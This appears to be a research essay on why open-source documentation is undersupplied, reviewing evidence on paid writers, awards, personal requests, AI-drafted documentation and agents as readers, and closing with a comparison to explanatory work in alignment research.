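Domenech Burin concludes that the money increased activity among existing contributors but didn't attract more of them or clear the backlog. The evidence for increased activity is stronger than the evidence for the other two findings. The study estimates a large increase in closed issues, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change, so it doesn't show that the backlog work was ineffective. She describes her estimates as showing the direction of the effects rather than their precise size. The four contracts also paid for quite different work.

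She didn't measure documentation separately, and her measures would be poor ones for it anyway. A project that hires a technical writer will almost certainly have more documentation pull requests, but it may not have more readers who understand the software. Osborne and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure the effects of public funding, and that contributions other than code are particularly hard to value.

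Domenech Burin's idea for a better control group could carry over to documentation. She would have preferred to compare funded projects with ones that narrowly missed out, but those projects hadn't consented to the use of their data. Google had 52 unsuccessful applicants in 2021 and 36 in 2022. It could have asked applicants for consent, randomly chosen which to fund among those it rated about equally, and a year later given newcomers the same task in both groups of projects. Even 30 projects in each group would have been better evidence of whether the writers helped than several years of satisfaction figures.

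### Does pay drive volunteers away?

Paying a writer might reduce volunteer work in two ways. Volunteers may do less, as Ana did when a grant covered her first four hours. They may also enjoy the work less, or feel less responsible for it, once somebody else is paid for it. Osborne and colleagues mention that some open-source developers think money ruins everything. They also mention research on the Rust programming language, in which some volunteers thought paid developers did boring work and rarely cared about documentation. That research recorded what volunteers believed, and volunteers who complain about paid colleagues may still keep contributing.

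Domenech Burin found little sign that volunteers left. The number of contributors to the funded projects barely differed from her prediction, but the estimate is very uncertain, and a headcount would miss volunteers who stayed but did less. Osborne and colleagues cite studies in which small donations led maintainers to respond faster to reported problems, though those maintainers received the money themselves.

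The Season of Docs projects that mentioned volunteers usually said that more of them got involved. WasmEdge told Google that its number of documentation contributors rose from two to 25. Moja Global, which makes software for modelling carbon emissions, found so much interest that it set up a documentation working group. A contributor to ArviZ, a statistics library, said the writer's guidance helped the rest of the community continue the work to a higher standard. These examples can't settle how funding writers usually affects volunteering, because McKean chose many of them to show what the programme could achieve, and projects that lost volunteers had little reason to report it.

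Still, paying for tutorials should displace less volunteer work than paying for most other documentation, because few volunteers were writing them. The risk of displacement should be higher for small corrections, which newcomers often make as their first contribution. If a paid writer fixes every broken link and spelling mistake, as Catalyst's writer largely did, the project may lose some of the easiest ways for newcomers to join.

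Researchers could check whether the hired writers displaced other people's documentation work without running another programme, because open-source projects keep public records of who changed what. They could count the documentation changes made by everyone except the hired writer in the year before each grant, during it and in the year after. If those changes fell in funded projects but not in similar unfunded ones, that would suggest displacement. They should count tutorials separately from corrections, since the grants could easily have increased one and reduced the other.

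## Do rules, recognition and personal requests get more documentation written?

Projects that can't pay a writer can still refuse undocumented code, set aside a week for documentation, turn answers to questions into documentation pages, reward contributors, or ask a particular person to write something. The best evidence on these remedies comes from two randomised experiments on Wikipedia, where volunteers also explain things to strangers. The evidence for the other remedies is mostly people's accounts of their own projects.

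### Refusing code that has no documentation

Some projects, including NumPy, accept a new feature only once its author has documented it. The rule makes the author responsible for the documentation, so nobody can wait for someone else to write it. It also gives the author a personal reason to write it, because they want the feature accepted.

That reason is weaker than it looks, because an open-source licence lets programmers use a change in their own copy of the software even if the project rejects it. If the project accepts the change, they gain some credit and no longer have to redo the work for each new version. Suppose that work would take six hours over the next few years. A programmer who cares only about saving that time will spend two hours on a reference page to get the feature accepted, but won't spend 20 hours on a tutorial. If the project insisted on a tutorial, it would get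 neither the tutorial nor the feature. A project can probably require more from contributors whose employers depend on the feature.

NumPy's reference is mostly complete but short of examples, which is what we would expect if authors write only what the rule requires. It might have been nearly as complete without the rule, though, because authors who want users have their own reason to document their work. Geiger and colleagues interviewed people who knew of features that went unused because nobody had documented them. Researchers could measure what such a rule adds by comparing the functions a project accepted just before introducing it with those it accepted just after.

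Software can partly enforce documentation rules. A program can check that a function has a reference entry, and some tools run every example in a gallery each time they rebuild the documentation. If a later change to the code breaks an example, the maintainers find out straight away, which limits documentation drift. But a maintainer still has to judge whether a newcomer would understand the explanation, and may not want to reject good code because of a bad paragraph.

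Another approach is to write the documentation before the code. Tom Preston-Werner, a founder of GitHub, recommended in 2010 that programmers start with the README, because they don't know what they are building until they have described it. Apple (2017), in *Fixing docs one README at a time*, endorses this as a way to keep up with documentation. A programmer who finds a design awkward to explain can then change it before building it. This practice is harder to turn into a rule, though, because reviewers see only the finished work and can't tell which part came first.

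A project could also apply the rule to releases instead of features, for example by publishing a major version only after a newcomer had used it to work through the beginner's tutorial. The whole team would then have a reason to keep the tutorial correct, though users might have to wait for fixes if no newcomer volunteered.

### Documentation sprints

A documentation sprint, such as the Docathon that Geiger and colleagues studied, is a short event at which people write documentation together. It should help people who mean to write but always find something more urgent to do, and there seem to be plenty of them. When Holdgraf and Varoquaux surveyed open-source contributors at a scientific computing conference, respondents thought on average that they should spend roughly 20 percent more time on documentation than they did.

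Participants in the Docathon worked at the main institute, at two partner institutes and online. The organisers opened the week with talks on the different kinds of documentation and how to write each, then let people choose what to work on. One participant turned the slides from a course they had taught into a tutorial. This takes less work than starting from nothing, because the teacher has already decided what to explain and in what order. A project could ask for such material before a sprint starts.

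The organisers also wanted to help people who hoped to join a project but didn't know how. Newcomers who improve a page learn how to submit a pull request without having to defend a change to the code. At a sprint, a newcomer who notices a missing step can ask an expert what it should be.

Geiger and colleagues studied how and why people worked, so their research is little help in judging how much useful documentation a sprint produces. Counting accepted changes could mislead organisers, because a hundred corrected spellings would look better than one good tutorial. They could instead check how much of the new text is still in place a year later, and how many newcomers contributed again. They would also need to know what participants would have written without the event, because a sprint achieves very little if it only gets the same work done a month earlier.

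Sprints also give reviewers a lot of work at once. If 40 people each submit two changes that take half an hour each to review, the maintainers have 40 hours of reviewing to do. Two maintainers with four spare hours a week each would need five weeks, and some newcomers would probably have lost interest by then.

### Turning repeated questions into pages

Maintainers often answer the same question many times, and each answer is a rough draft of a page. Rich Bowen, in a 2017 conference talk that Apple describes, advised maintainers to work out why people keep asking "that stupid question", since the documentation is often at fault. A maintainer can act on this advice in four steps:

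1. Keep a record of the questions people ask and the replies that worked.
2. When a question has come up several times, put the best reply on a public page.
3. Send the next person who asks a link to the page, and find out whether it solved their problem.
4. If it didn't, add whatever was missing.

The last two steps bring in confused readers, without whom experts can't notice what they have left out. The page also saves its author time, as it did for the interviewee in Geiger and colleagues' study who posted one after about the fifth email.

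When many people share the questions, a page saves each of them too little time to matter, as in the earlier example of twenty users who each answered the same question a dozen times. If one person gave all 240 replies, at five minutes each, and sending a link took one minute, a page would save that person 16 hours and take eight to write. Projects could therefore divide questions by subject, so that the same person gets the same question every time. Weekly turns would work less well, because most of the saving would go to whoever was on duty later.

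Repeated questions are a biased guide to what a project lacks, because they come only from people who cared enough to ask. A project that writes only in response to questions may accumulate many fixes for particular problems but have no introduction. Sometimes the software is at fault, and rewording a confusing error message would help more people than writing a page about it.

Any busy project could test this remedy with little effort. The maintainers would list the 30 questions they hear most often, write pages answering 15 of them chosen at random, and count how often each question came up over the next three months. If only the questions with pages became rarer, the pages would be the likely reason.

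### An award for new contributors

Contributors often say that documentation earns too little recognition. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, worked with the German-language Wikipedia to test the effect of a small amount of recognition. The site was struggling to keep new editors. Experienced editors often delete newcomers' work or greet them with warnings.

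Each month a program identified about 3,000 people who had just edited an article for the first time. Gallus kept those who had edited at least twice, with their first and last edits at least five days apart, and removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts. About 370 people remained, and she chose 150 of them at random for an award called "Edelweiss with Star". Winners received a message and a picture on their public discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a list kept by Wikipedia's Swiss section. Several respected editors had put their names to the award, which came with no money. Gallus didn't tell anyone that she had chosen the winners at random.

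She ran eleven rounds between September 2012 and July 2013, and compared 1,617 winners with 2,390 similar newcomers who got nothing.

| Share who... | Award | No award |
|---|---|---|
| made any edit in the next month | 42% | 35% |
| edited an article in the next month | 36% | 32% |
| posted on discussion pages in the next month | 19% | 13% |
| made any edit in months 1 to 3 | 52% | 47% |
| made any edit in months 10 to 12 | 26% | 23% |
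| made any edit in months 13 to 15 | 21% | 20% |

All these differences except the last are statistically significant. Winners were still ahead when Gallus looked at the first two months together, so the award didn't just bring forward edits that people would have made a little later. The later figures are harder to interpret because some winners went on to receive further awards, which a committee did not assign at random.

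For every 150 awards, about ten more newcomers were active the following month, and about six more were editing articles. That is a good result for awards that cost almost nothing. If the effect were the same size in a project with 30 new documentation writers a year, about two more of them would be active the following month, and one of those two might eventually become a maintainer.

Gallus warned against making too much of a single surprising experiment. If p is the probability we gave a finding before seeing the result, she calculates the probability that it is true as:

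0.99p ÷ [0.99p + 0.05(1 − p)]

Someone who had thought there was a 10 percent chance that such awards work should now put the chance at about 69 percent. That figure is probably too low for her main result, because the formula counts only whether a result passed the usual 5 percent significance test, and the difference in the first month passed it by a wide margin.

The award also can't have worked by helping people's careers, because nobody else knew who was behind the winners' pseudonyms. So credit can matter even without Lerner and Tirole's signalling incentive. Gallus thinks winners may have come to see themselves as members of the community, which fits with more of them joining in the routine work of coordinating with other editors.

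The award might do less for documentation. It went to people who had already come back at least once, so it isn't evidence about how to persuade someone to write their first page. Gallus measured whether people stayed, and someone who only corrected commas counted as staying. Awards also lose their value if everybody gets one, and a winner chosen from thousands of newcomers may feel prouder than one chosen from the three people who edited a small library's manual.

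### Asking a particular person

Unlike an award, a request can bring in people who have never contributed. Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2024), in *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, asked academic economists to comment on Wikipedia articles. An earlier working paper of the same title (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Between May and December 2016, the researchers emailed 3,974 economists, asking each to spend 10 to 20 minutes on articles in their own field. Those who agreed saw the article beside a box for comments, so they didn't have to learn how to edit Wikipedia. A program then posted the comments for Wikipedia's editors to use.

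The emails differed in two ways. All of them mentioned that a typical article gets 426 views a month, and half added that the economist's articles would each have had more than 1,000. Some also said that the articles might cite the economist's own research, and some of these promised a public acknowledgement as well. The supplement to the published article, Chen, Farzan and colleagues' *Electronic Companion*, gives the share of people who said yes, out of the 3,346 who opened the email:

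| Email | Typical readership only | Over 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 44.8% | 44.9% |
| Articles may cite your work | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| May cite your work, plus acknowledgement | 47.8% | 49.6% |

Nearly half of the economists agreed even to the plain request. Two of the researchers had earlier asked 9,532 psychologists to review Wikipedia articles, and only 2 percent agreed. The emails to economists named each person's field in the subject line, which may partly explain the difference, but the two studies differed in other ways too.

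The wording made much less difference. Mentioning citations raised the share of yeses by about six percentage points when the email also promised a large readership. That effect is statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers correct for making many comparisons. Their analysis plan, *Motivating Contributions to Public Information Goods* (2018), is dated more than a year after they sent the last emails, so it protects less against chance findings than a plan written before they had any data.

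Only 512 of the 1,603 economists who agreed went on to comment on anything. They wrote 1,188 comments, and the program posted 1,097 of them. By December 2019 Wikipedia's editors had worked 114 into the articles, or about one for every 35 economists emailed. Better comments were more likely to be used, so some of the others may not have been worth including. But the editors had to read every comment and decide what to do with it, much as maintainers have to review whatever a technical writer produces.

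None of the messages had a significant effect on whether people commented or how much they wrote. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since about 560 people opened each version of the email and only 15 percent commented. A difference of four percentage points between two versions could easily be chance. In the 2020 paper, economists who had been promised an acknowledgement wrote better comments, but that comparison covered only the people who commented, and the promise may have affected who did. When the researchers later counted those who didn't comment as having contributed nothing, the difference disappeared.

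The economists did write more when an article was close to their own research. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the words in the article with those in the economist's abstracts. Comments were about 18 percent longer for each standard deviation of extra similarity. Their theory offers a reason, which a simplified version makes easier to see:

hours = m × (B − r) ÷ k

Here B is what the expert gains from each hour of commenting, including the satisfaction of helping readers, and r is what an hour of other work would be worth to them. m is how well the task matches their expertise, from 0 to 1, and k is how quickly the work becomes tiresome. With B at 3, r at 2 and k at 0.5, an expert gives one hour if m is 0.5 and two hours if it is 1. If r is greater than B, the expert does nothing, however good the match. This fits the finding that economists whose work attracted more readers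 were more likely to refuse. The University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content* (2024) adds that experts may enjoy their own subject more and care more that the public gets it right.

The researchers didn't assign good and bad matches at random, so the link between better matches and longer comments is only a correlation. It still affected how they interpreted the experiment. In 2020 they described the possible citation as a private benefit, but by 2024 they treated it as a sign that the article suited the expert. The message conveys both, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. But adding a public acknowledgement didn't raise the response any further, which makes the later interpretation somewhat more plausible.

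Chen and colleagues' acknowledgement may have failed where Gallus's award worked because of who gave the credit. The acknowledgement appeared on a page used by Wikipedia's economics editors, whom few economists need to impress. Gallus's award went to newcomers who had just joined the community honouring them. If that is the reason, a documentation award should motivate aspiring maintainers more than outside experts.

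For an open-source project, the economists' experiment suggests making requests specific. "Help us with the docs" is addressed to everybody, so each person can leave it to the others. When someone reports a problem after struggling through the installation, a maintainer could instead ask them to add the missing step. The change should also be easy to make. Apple, who set up a free editing service for READMEs in 2017, advised projects to let people correct text without installing software or passing automatic checks.

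An offer of help may also not reach the projects that need it. Few projects asked for Apple's service, and Apple suspected that those with the worst documentation were the least likely to look for help. When Apple approached projects directly, some never replied, but most were happy to accept.

### Choosing between the remedies

The table puts the remedies in order of the strength of their evidence, starting with the strongest.

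| Remedy | Evidence | Part of the shortage it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Awards for newcomers | A large randomised experiment, on Wikipedia, that measured staying | Too few people who keep contributing |
| Personal requests | A large randomised experiment on wording, and a correlation with expertise | Pages that need a particular person's knowledge |
| Documentation rules | NumPy's good reference and weaker tutorials, and interviews | Reference pages for new features |
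| Pages from repeated questions | Individual accounts | How-to guides and fixes for common problems |
| Sprints | Interviews with people who took part | Work that people intend to do and put off |

The top two remedies have the best evidence partly because Wikipedia is an easy place to run experiments, so the order doesn't show which remedy would help a project most. Awards, requests and sprints all give maintainers more text to check. When maintainers write a page that answers repeated questions, they get the time back, so this is probably the best place to start if they are already overstretched, even though the evidence for it is thin.

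None of the five gives anyone a strong reason to spend 40 hours on a beginner's tutorial. A sprint is too short, a rule that demanded a tutorial would drive contributors away, and the economists were willing to give only 20 minutes. Projects that lack a good introduction may still need to pay someone to write it, or find the unusual volunteer who enjoys doing so.

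## Does AI-written documentation end the shortage?

An AI system can draft a beginner's tutorial in minutes, so a project no longer has to find someone willing to spend 40 hours writing one. But someone still has to check the draft and correct it whenever the software changes, so AI drafts alone are unlikely to end the shortage. AI agents also read documentation on users' behalf, which may give maintainers less reason to write it.

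### Cheap drafts and expensive checking

In the earlier example, a page took a technical writer 30 hours and a maintainer ten. An AI draft saves the writer's 30 hours, but the maintainer still finishes only two pages in five weeks, because the maintainer's time was always the limit. The ten hours might shrink because nobody has to teach a writer how the project works, or grow because AI systems can make mistakes in fluent prose that a tired reviewer will miss.

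Saffron (2025), in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, describes the same problem with code. He helps run several open-source projects and complains that AI tools can generate hundreds of lines in minutes, while reviewing them still takes a lot of work.

An AI draft helps more when the person asking for it already knows the software. A maintainer who dislikes writing, or lacks confidence in English, can check the draft against what they know and correct it fairly quickly. A newcomer who asks for a tutorial because they don't understand the software can't tell whether the tutorial is right, so somebody else has to check it.

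### Who checks what agents write?

In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) compared 1,997 pull requests about documentation. Coding agents, AI programs that carry out a programming task and submit the result, wrote 1,478 of them (74 percent), and people wrote the other 519. The 74 percent is not an estimate of agents' share of documentation work in open source.

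The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection that covers only projects where an agent had submitted something. Yamasaki and colleagues then kept only projects with more than 500 stars, which are bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. The two AIDev tables they started from listed 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, so agents were likely to have the higher count.

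The researchers also relied on AIDev's labels to identify documentation pull requests. By their count, 29 percent of those from agents and 17 percent of those from humans didn't change any documentation files. Without them, the agents' share of documentation pull requests would be about 71 percent. Some of them may still have improved documentation, because the researchers classified files by name and location, and the text of a reference page like NumPy's is inside a code file.

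To see whether people corrected the agents' work, Yamasaki and colleagues looked for files that a person had changed after an agent had, and found 119. In 17, the person deleted more lines than the agent had added. In the other 102, an average of 87 percent of the agent's lines survived, and in 41 of those the person deleted nothing. If none of the agent's text survived in the 17, the average for all 119 would be about 74 percent.

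Lines written by agents may survive because they are good or because nobody read them closely. The researchers counted deleted lines but not review comments, so they couldn't distinguish a maintainer who made an agent rewrite a page three times before accepting it from one who accepted it unread. The 119 files also exclude those that an agent wrote and no person edited afterward, which are the most likely to have gone unchecked.

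More worryingly, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) found in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* that when an agent had changed both code and documentation, half of the accepted pull requests were merged within 40 seconds, which is too little time to review a page. The person who instructed the agent may have read its work before submitting it, but many projects evidently have no second reader.

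### When the code changes and the documentation doesn't

In a study mainly about documentation drift, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn examined 29,669 pull requests from the AIDev dataset that changed code. Agents wrote all of them between December 2024 and August 2025, in 2,585 repositories. In 63.2 percent, the agent changed no documentation file. The share varied from 48 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code to 73 percent for Devin. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects how people used one product in 2025.

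Many of these changes didn't need any documentation. Agents left documentation alone in 77.5 percent of refactoring changes, which reorganise code without altering what it does. They also left it alone in 55.2 percent of changes that added features, which is more troubling because users can't easily find a feature that nobody has described. The researchers couldn't see documentation written inside code files or on separate websites, which makes the 55.2 percent figure too high, but they also counted any edit to a documentation file, even an unrelated line in a list of recent changes, which makes it too low.

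We don't know how often people do the same, so the 63.2 percent is not evidence that agents neglect documentation more than people do. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn couldn't calculate a human figure because AIDev doesn't list the files that human pull requests changed. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* that fewer than 1 percent of pull requests in popular projects come with a change to the README, but this isn't comparable because a README is only one of a project's documentation files. Researchers could calculate a human figure by retrieving file lists from GitHub for a random sample of human changes to code, as Yamasaki and colleagues did for their human documentation pull requests.

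De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also followed each changed file for 90 days. Later pull requests that touched the same file included documentation 48 percent of the time if the original pull request had included it, and 24 percent of the time if it hadn't. Some of this difference is between projects, since a project that documents one change will probably document the next. Within the same project, the difference was about 19 percentage points, with a plausible range from 3 to 35. The later documentation might also have been about something else, so the 24 percent figure doesn't show that anyone went back and documented the original change.

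Files changed without documentation were slightly more likely to need a bug fix within 90 days (16.6 percent against 14.9 percent), but the researchers don't claim that missing documentation caused the bugs.

A single outdated instruction can waste many hours of maintainers' time. Gao and colleagues describe how a change at YouTube in February 2023 broke youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. Its developers fixed the code the next day but didn't publish a new version. The README still told users to run an update command, which reported that they already had the latest version. Over the next three and a half months, users opened 670 issues, 518 of them about this problem. If each of those took five minutes to read and close, maintainers spent about 43 hours on a mistake that they could have corrected with one paragraph.

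AI systems might help by warning maintainers when a change makes the documentation wrong. Gao and colleagues built a tool that reads a pull request and points to the README paragraphs it affects. They tested it on 25,511 pull requests from 714 projects and judged its warnings by whether the developers had edited the README. The best version caught half of the pull requests that came with a README edit, and 28 percent of its warnings were correct.

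Suppose a project receives 10,000 pull requests and 100 of them need a change to the README. The tool would give about 180 warnings and catch 50 of the 100. At two minutes each, a maintainer could check the warnings in six hours, far less work than checking all 10,000 pull requests. But the README would still be out of date in 50 places. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably correct, because Gao and colleagues found cases where developers had overlooked an update and made it later.

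The tool might not have caught the bad instruction in youtube-dl. Gao and colleagues think that a check on the pull request containing the fix could have exposed it, but the update command was wrong only because no release followed, and a tool that reads code changes has no obvious way to detect that.

### Testing generated documentation

In *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) judged documentation by how much a language model could learn from it. They collected 4,170 pull requests that added features to 12 popular Python projects, and turned each into three tasks. The model had to determine whether the project had the feature, identify the files that implemented it, and fill in blanks in a description of how it worked. They gave it only the documentation passages that a search had ranked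 as most relevant.

The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a sample of 480 features, when it could read the longest passages. The file-finding score, out of 100, measures the overlap between the files the model named and the correct ones.

| What the model could read | Is the feature there? (guessing gives 50%) | Finding the files | Filling in the blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 32 | 20% |
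| Documentation written by people | 63% | 68 | 28% |
| Best AI-written documentation | 70% | 71 | 30% |
| Best AI-written documentation and source code | 76% | 80 | 31% |

Documentation from the best tool, RepoAgent, did slightly better than the human documentation on every task. The other three tools that wrote documentation for whole projects didn't consistently beat the human documentation. RepoAgent may also have had an advantage, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both its documentation and the descriptions from which the researchers made the questions. A model filling in blanks may do better if the documentation uses the same words as those descriptions.

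Wang and colleagues then gave the AI-written documentation to a coding agent and asked it to solve 57 problems that users had reported. The agent solved 25 (43.86 percent) with only the code and 30 (52.63 percent) with RepoAgent's documentation. The researchers describe this as a 20 percent improvement, which is correct as a proportion of the original 25. If the documentation made no difference and only five outcomes changed, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. The result is encouraging, and the four tools ranked in much the same order as they had on the questions, but the test is too small to establish how much documentation helps an agent.

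Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation*, turned international documentation standards and GitHub's style guide into criteria such as completeness and readability. They included these criteria in the instructions for an AI system that described each function and class in ten Python projects. A second AI system scored each description from 1 to 5 on the same criteria, and the first then revised it once. The final descriptions scored 12 to 17 percent higher than RepoAgent's.

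This comparison favours the new tool, because Han and colleagues had given it the criteria that the judge would use. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the same order. But Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a judge of this kind gave two descriptions of the same code full marks, although a model that read one filled in all four blanks and a model that read the other filled in none.

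Neither group gave a generated page to a newcomer and watched them use it. Both tested mainly descriptions of what pieces of code do, which are closest to the reference pages that projects such as NumPy already have. Newer AI systems may well write better documentation than the ones in these tests, but researchers would need to test the new systems' tutorials on beginners to find out whether AI has solved the harder part of the problem.

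### Agents as readers

If documentation helps a coding agent, a maintainer who uses one has a new reason to write it for their own benefit. The agent doesn't share the maintainer's memory of the project, so the maintainer may benefit from a good reference page every time the agent reads it. This is an inference, and it applies mostly to information the agent needs to change the code, rather than to beginners' tutorials.

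Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, argue that agents will weaken maintainers' incentives overall. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and letting an AI agent build it, often without looking at the open-source packages it uses. Their argument has five steps:

1. A developer builds a program, finds out how good it is, and decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost, which covers packaging, documentation and maintenance.
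2. The developer shares the program only if the rewards from its users exceed that cost. The rewards include reputation, job offers, consulting work and sales.
3. These rewards come from people who deal with the project directly, by visiting its documentation, reporting bugs or asking questions in public.
4. As agents improve, more people use the software through them. The agent reads the documentation in the user's place, so the maintainer gets nothing from that user.
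5. Fewer programs are then worth sharing. Because programmers build on existing packages, this also makes new programs more expensive to write.

Agents also make programming easier, which should encourage people to start more projects. Koren and colleagues calculate that this is not enough to make up for the loss. In their model, the number of shared packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of sharing. The reward per user and the number of packages both fall by the share of users who go through agents, so if 70 percent do, there are 70 percent fewer packages. With the researchers' preferred values for the other quantities, their formulas imply that users end up about 36 percent worse off, even though agents have made software easier to use.

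At the same 70 percent, cheaper programming can make up for a fall of only about 11 percent in the reward per user. For as many people to start projects as before, maintainers would need to get at least 84 percent of their rewards from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants. Alternatively, AI companies could pay them at least 84 percent of what a direct user is worth for each user who goes through an agent. Koren and colleagues favour payments like Spotify's to musicians, since AI companies could track which packages their agents load.

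Koren and colleagues keep the cost of sharing fixed, but that cost includes documentation, which agents can help write. By their formulas, if agents cut it by 70 percent as well, the number of shared packages wouldn't fall. Fewer projects would start and the average package would be about a third worse, but users would be roughly as well off as before. A cut that large seems unlikely while people still have to review the documentation and keep it accurate, but even a smaller one would make the predicted decline smaller.

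### What happened to Tailwind

Koren and colleagues' main example is Tailwind, a free tool for styling web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, wrote in a January 2026 comment quoted by Willison (2026) that traffic to Tailwind's documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. Revenue was down close to 80 percent, and he had just laid off three-quarters of his engineers. He said people found out about the company's paid products only through the documentation.

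Wathan also turned down a volunteer's offer to add a plain-text version of the documentation for language models. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*, he thought it would reduce traffic further. He therefore had a business reason to write excellent documentation for people, but also one to avoid making it convenient for agents.

Lost traffic can't easily explain the whole fall in revenue. If visitors had kept buying at the same rate, a 40 percent fall in traffic would have cut revenue by about 40 percent. Instead, each visit seems to bring in only about a third as much as before, though Wathan gave no starting date for the fall in revenue, so the two figures may cover different periods. Tailwind's company sold website templates, and AI agents can now produce something similar on request, so they may have replaced the templates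 as well as the advertisement for them.

Tailwind has survived. In September 2026 its team joined Shopify, an online-shopping company that uses Tailwind heavily. *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (Wathan, 2026) reports that people install Tailwind more than 110 million times a week, and says it will stay free and the same team will maintain it. Tailwind Labs has stopped accepting new customers for its paid products, so the documentation no longer has to bring in sales. Tailwind now depends on one large user's willingness to pay, as the Linux man-pages depend on a few sponsors, and a less popular project might not find such a user.

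### How far does the argument apply?

*Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, a reply to the paper, rejects its assumption that open-source projects earn their money through users' participation. This is a fair criticism of generalizing from Tailwind to all open source, since many projects earn nothing and others are funded by grants. But Koren and colleagues count reputation and job opportunities among the rewards, so their argument also covers unpaid maintainers.

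The prediction of collapse leaves out the benefit programmers get from using what they write, which agents don't threaten. Someone who fixes a bug to save 30 hours of their own work still saves 30 hours if nobody visits the project's website, and publishing the fix may take little extra effort. So the prediction is probably too pessimistic for code, though it may be more accurate for tutorials, whose authors depend more on what readers give back. If so, vibe coding would widen the gap between code and documentation.

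The size of the effect is also uncertain because nobody has measured some of the quantities behind it. Koren and colleagues borrowed their estimate of how readily users switch between packages from research on video games. They also acknowledge that agents may affect some packages much more than others. A package that people install only because other software requires it had few readers to lose.

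Evidence from other projects is thin. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT reduced activity on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow by about 25 percent within six months. According to *who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, Koren's team also experimented with six coding models, and packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the engagement that sustains maintainers. In *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a contributor to the web framework Django worries that falling traffic would make the project less attractive to sponsors, but adds that Django doesn't measure visits to its website.

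Maintainers may lose help as well as rewards. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review that adopts Koren and colleagues' model, lists documentation among the contributions that users stop making. Experts rely on confused readers to notice a missing step, but an agent may work around the gap without reporting it. People could instruct their agents to report such problems, but a maintainer would have to check every report. The maintainer of curl, the data-transfer tool, has said that 20 percent of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text, and that volunteers spent hours reviewing vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

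## Is explanatory work in alignment research undersupplied for the same reasons?

The reasons are probably only partly the same. An explanation of someone's alignment research, like a software tutorial, takes one person a lot of time and can help many others, and the researcher who had the idea needs it least. But alignment researchers usually have a salary or a grant, they have hundreds of readers rather than millions, and people often write explanations in order to understand an idea themselves. There is also less evidence that alignment lacks good explanations. GitHub asked thousands of people about documentation, whereas the claim about alignment rests on what a few people have said about their own field.

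### Why good researchers don't stop to explain

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter argue that few researchers work on distillation because good researchers lose too much by taking time away from new results, and people who would gladly spend their careers explaining have no career path, nowhere to train and few role models. Their colleagues also don't regard the work as a real contribution. Olah and Carter think lots of people want to explain research, so they don't blame the shortage on dislike of the work. They think some researchers do want their work to look difficult, perhaps because it isn't very interesting or because they don't want competitors to catch up, but that this doesn't drive most of the good researchers they know.

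A good researcher is like the programmer who puts off writing a tutorial because there is always another bug to fix. Someone who wants to work on distillation has a different problem, closer to the low credit that documentation writers complain about. A salaried distillation job would solve that problem, but would do little for a researcher with a promising result to pursue.

*Research debt, double distilled* (2017), a blog post replying to Olah and Carter, adds that distillers care little about being first to a result and "tend to disappear quickly" where only being first is rewarded. If so, the researchers who remain mostly prefer finding new results, and a survey of them would underestimate how many people would like to explain things.

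Olah and Carter were describing their own experience in machine learning, and they acknowledged that other fields might be different. Olah had benefited greatly from informal support for his explanations, though he thought it too unreliable to build a career on. So their account is a well-informed opinion, and Olah later changed his mind about part of it.

### How many readers does an explanation need?

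Olah and Carter also give an argument about costs. If an explainer spends a hours on an explanation and each of N readers spends b hours understanding it, the total effort is:

a + bN

The explainer puts in the effort a once, however many people read the result, but every reader has to put in b. Spending longer on the explanation is therefore worthwhile if it reduces b enough. If 100 extra hours of work on an explanation save each reader two hours, 50 readers are enough to make up the time. If they save each reader only 15 minutes, it takes 400. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in total.

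Olah and Carter apply the same reasoning to a group of *N* researchers who are all trying to follow one another's work. Each spends *a* hours writing one explanation and *b* hours reading each of the others, for a total of *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) hours. As the group grows, reading takes up more time, until people protect themselves by specialising and the field fragments.

An invented example shows why the group might not fix this on its own. Suppose each researcher has 200 hours a year for explaining and reading. If everyone spends 20 hours explaining their work, and each colleague's work then takes five hours to understand, a researcher can keep up with 36 colleagues. If everyone spends 60 hours and each colleague's work takes two hours to understand, a researcher can keep up with 70. But a researcher who spends 20 hours while everyone else spends 60 can keep up with 90, and one who spends 60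 while everyone else spends 20 can keep up with only 28. This is free riding, though Olah and Carter don't use the term. Each researcher who cares only about following the others does best by explaining less, even though all of them would be better off if they all explained more.

### How many people work on alignment?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, gives the latest detailed estimate of the field's size. McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, which includes alignment, and estimated the full-time-equivalent staff at each. His totals were about 600 for technical research and 500 for non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimates.

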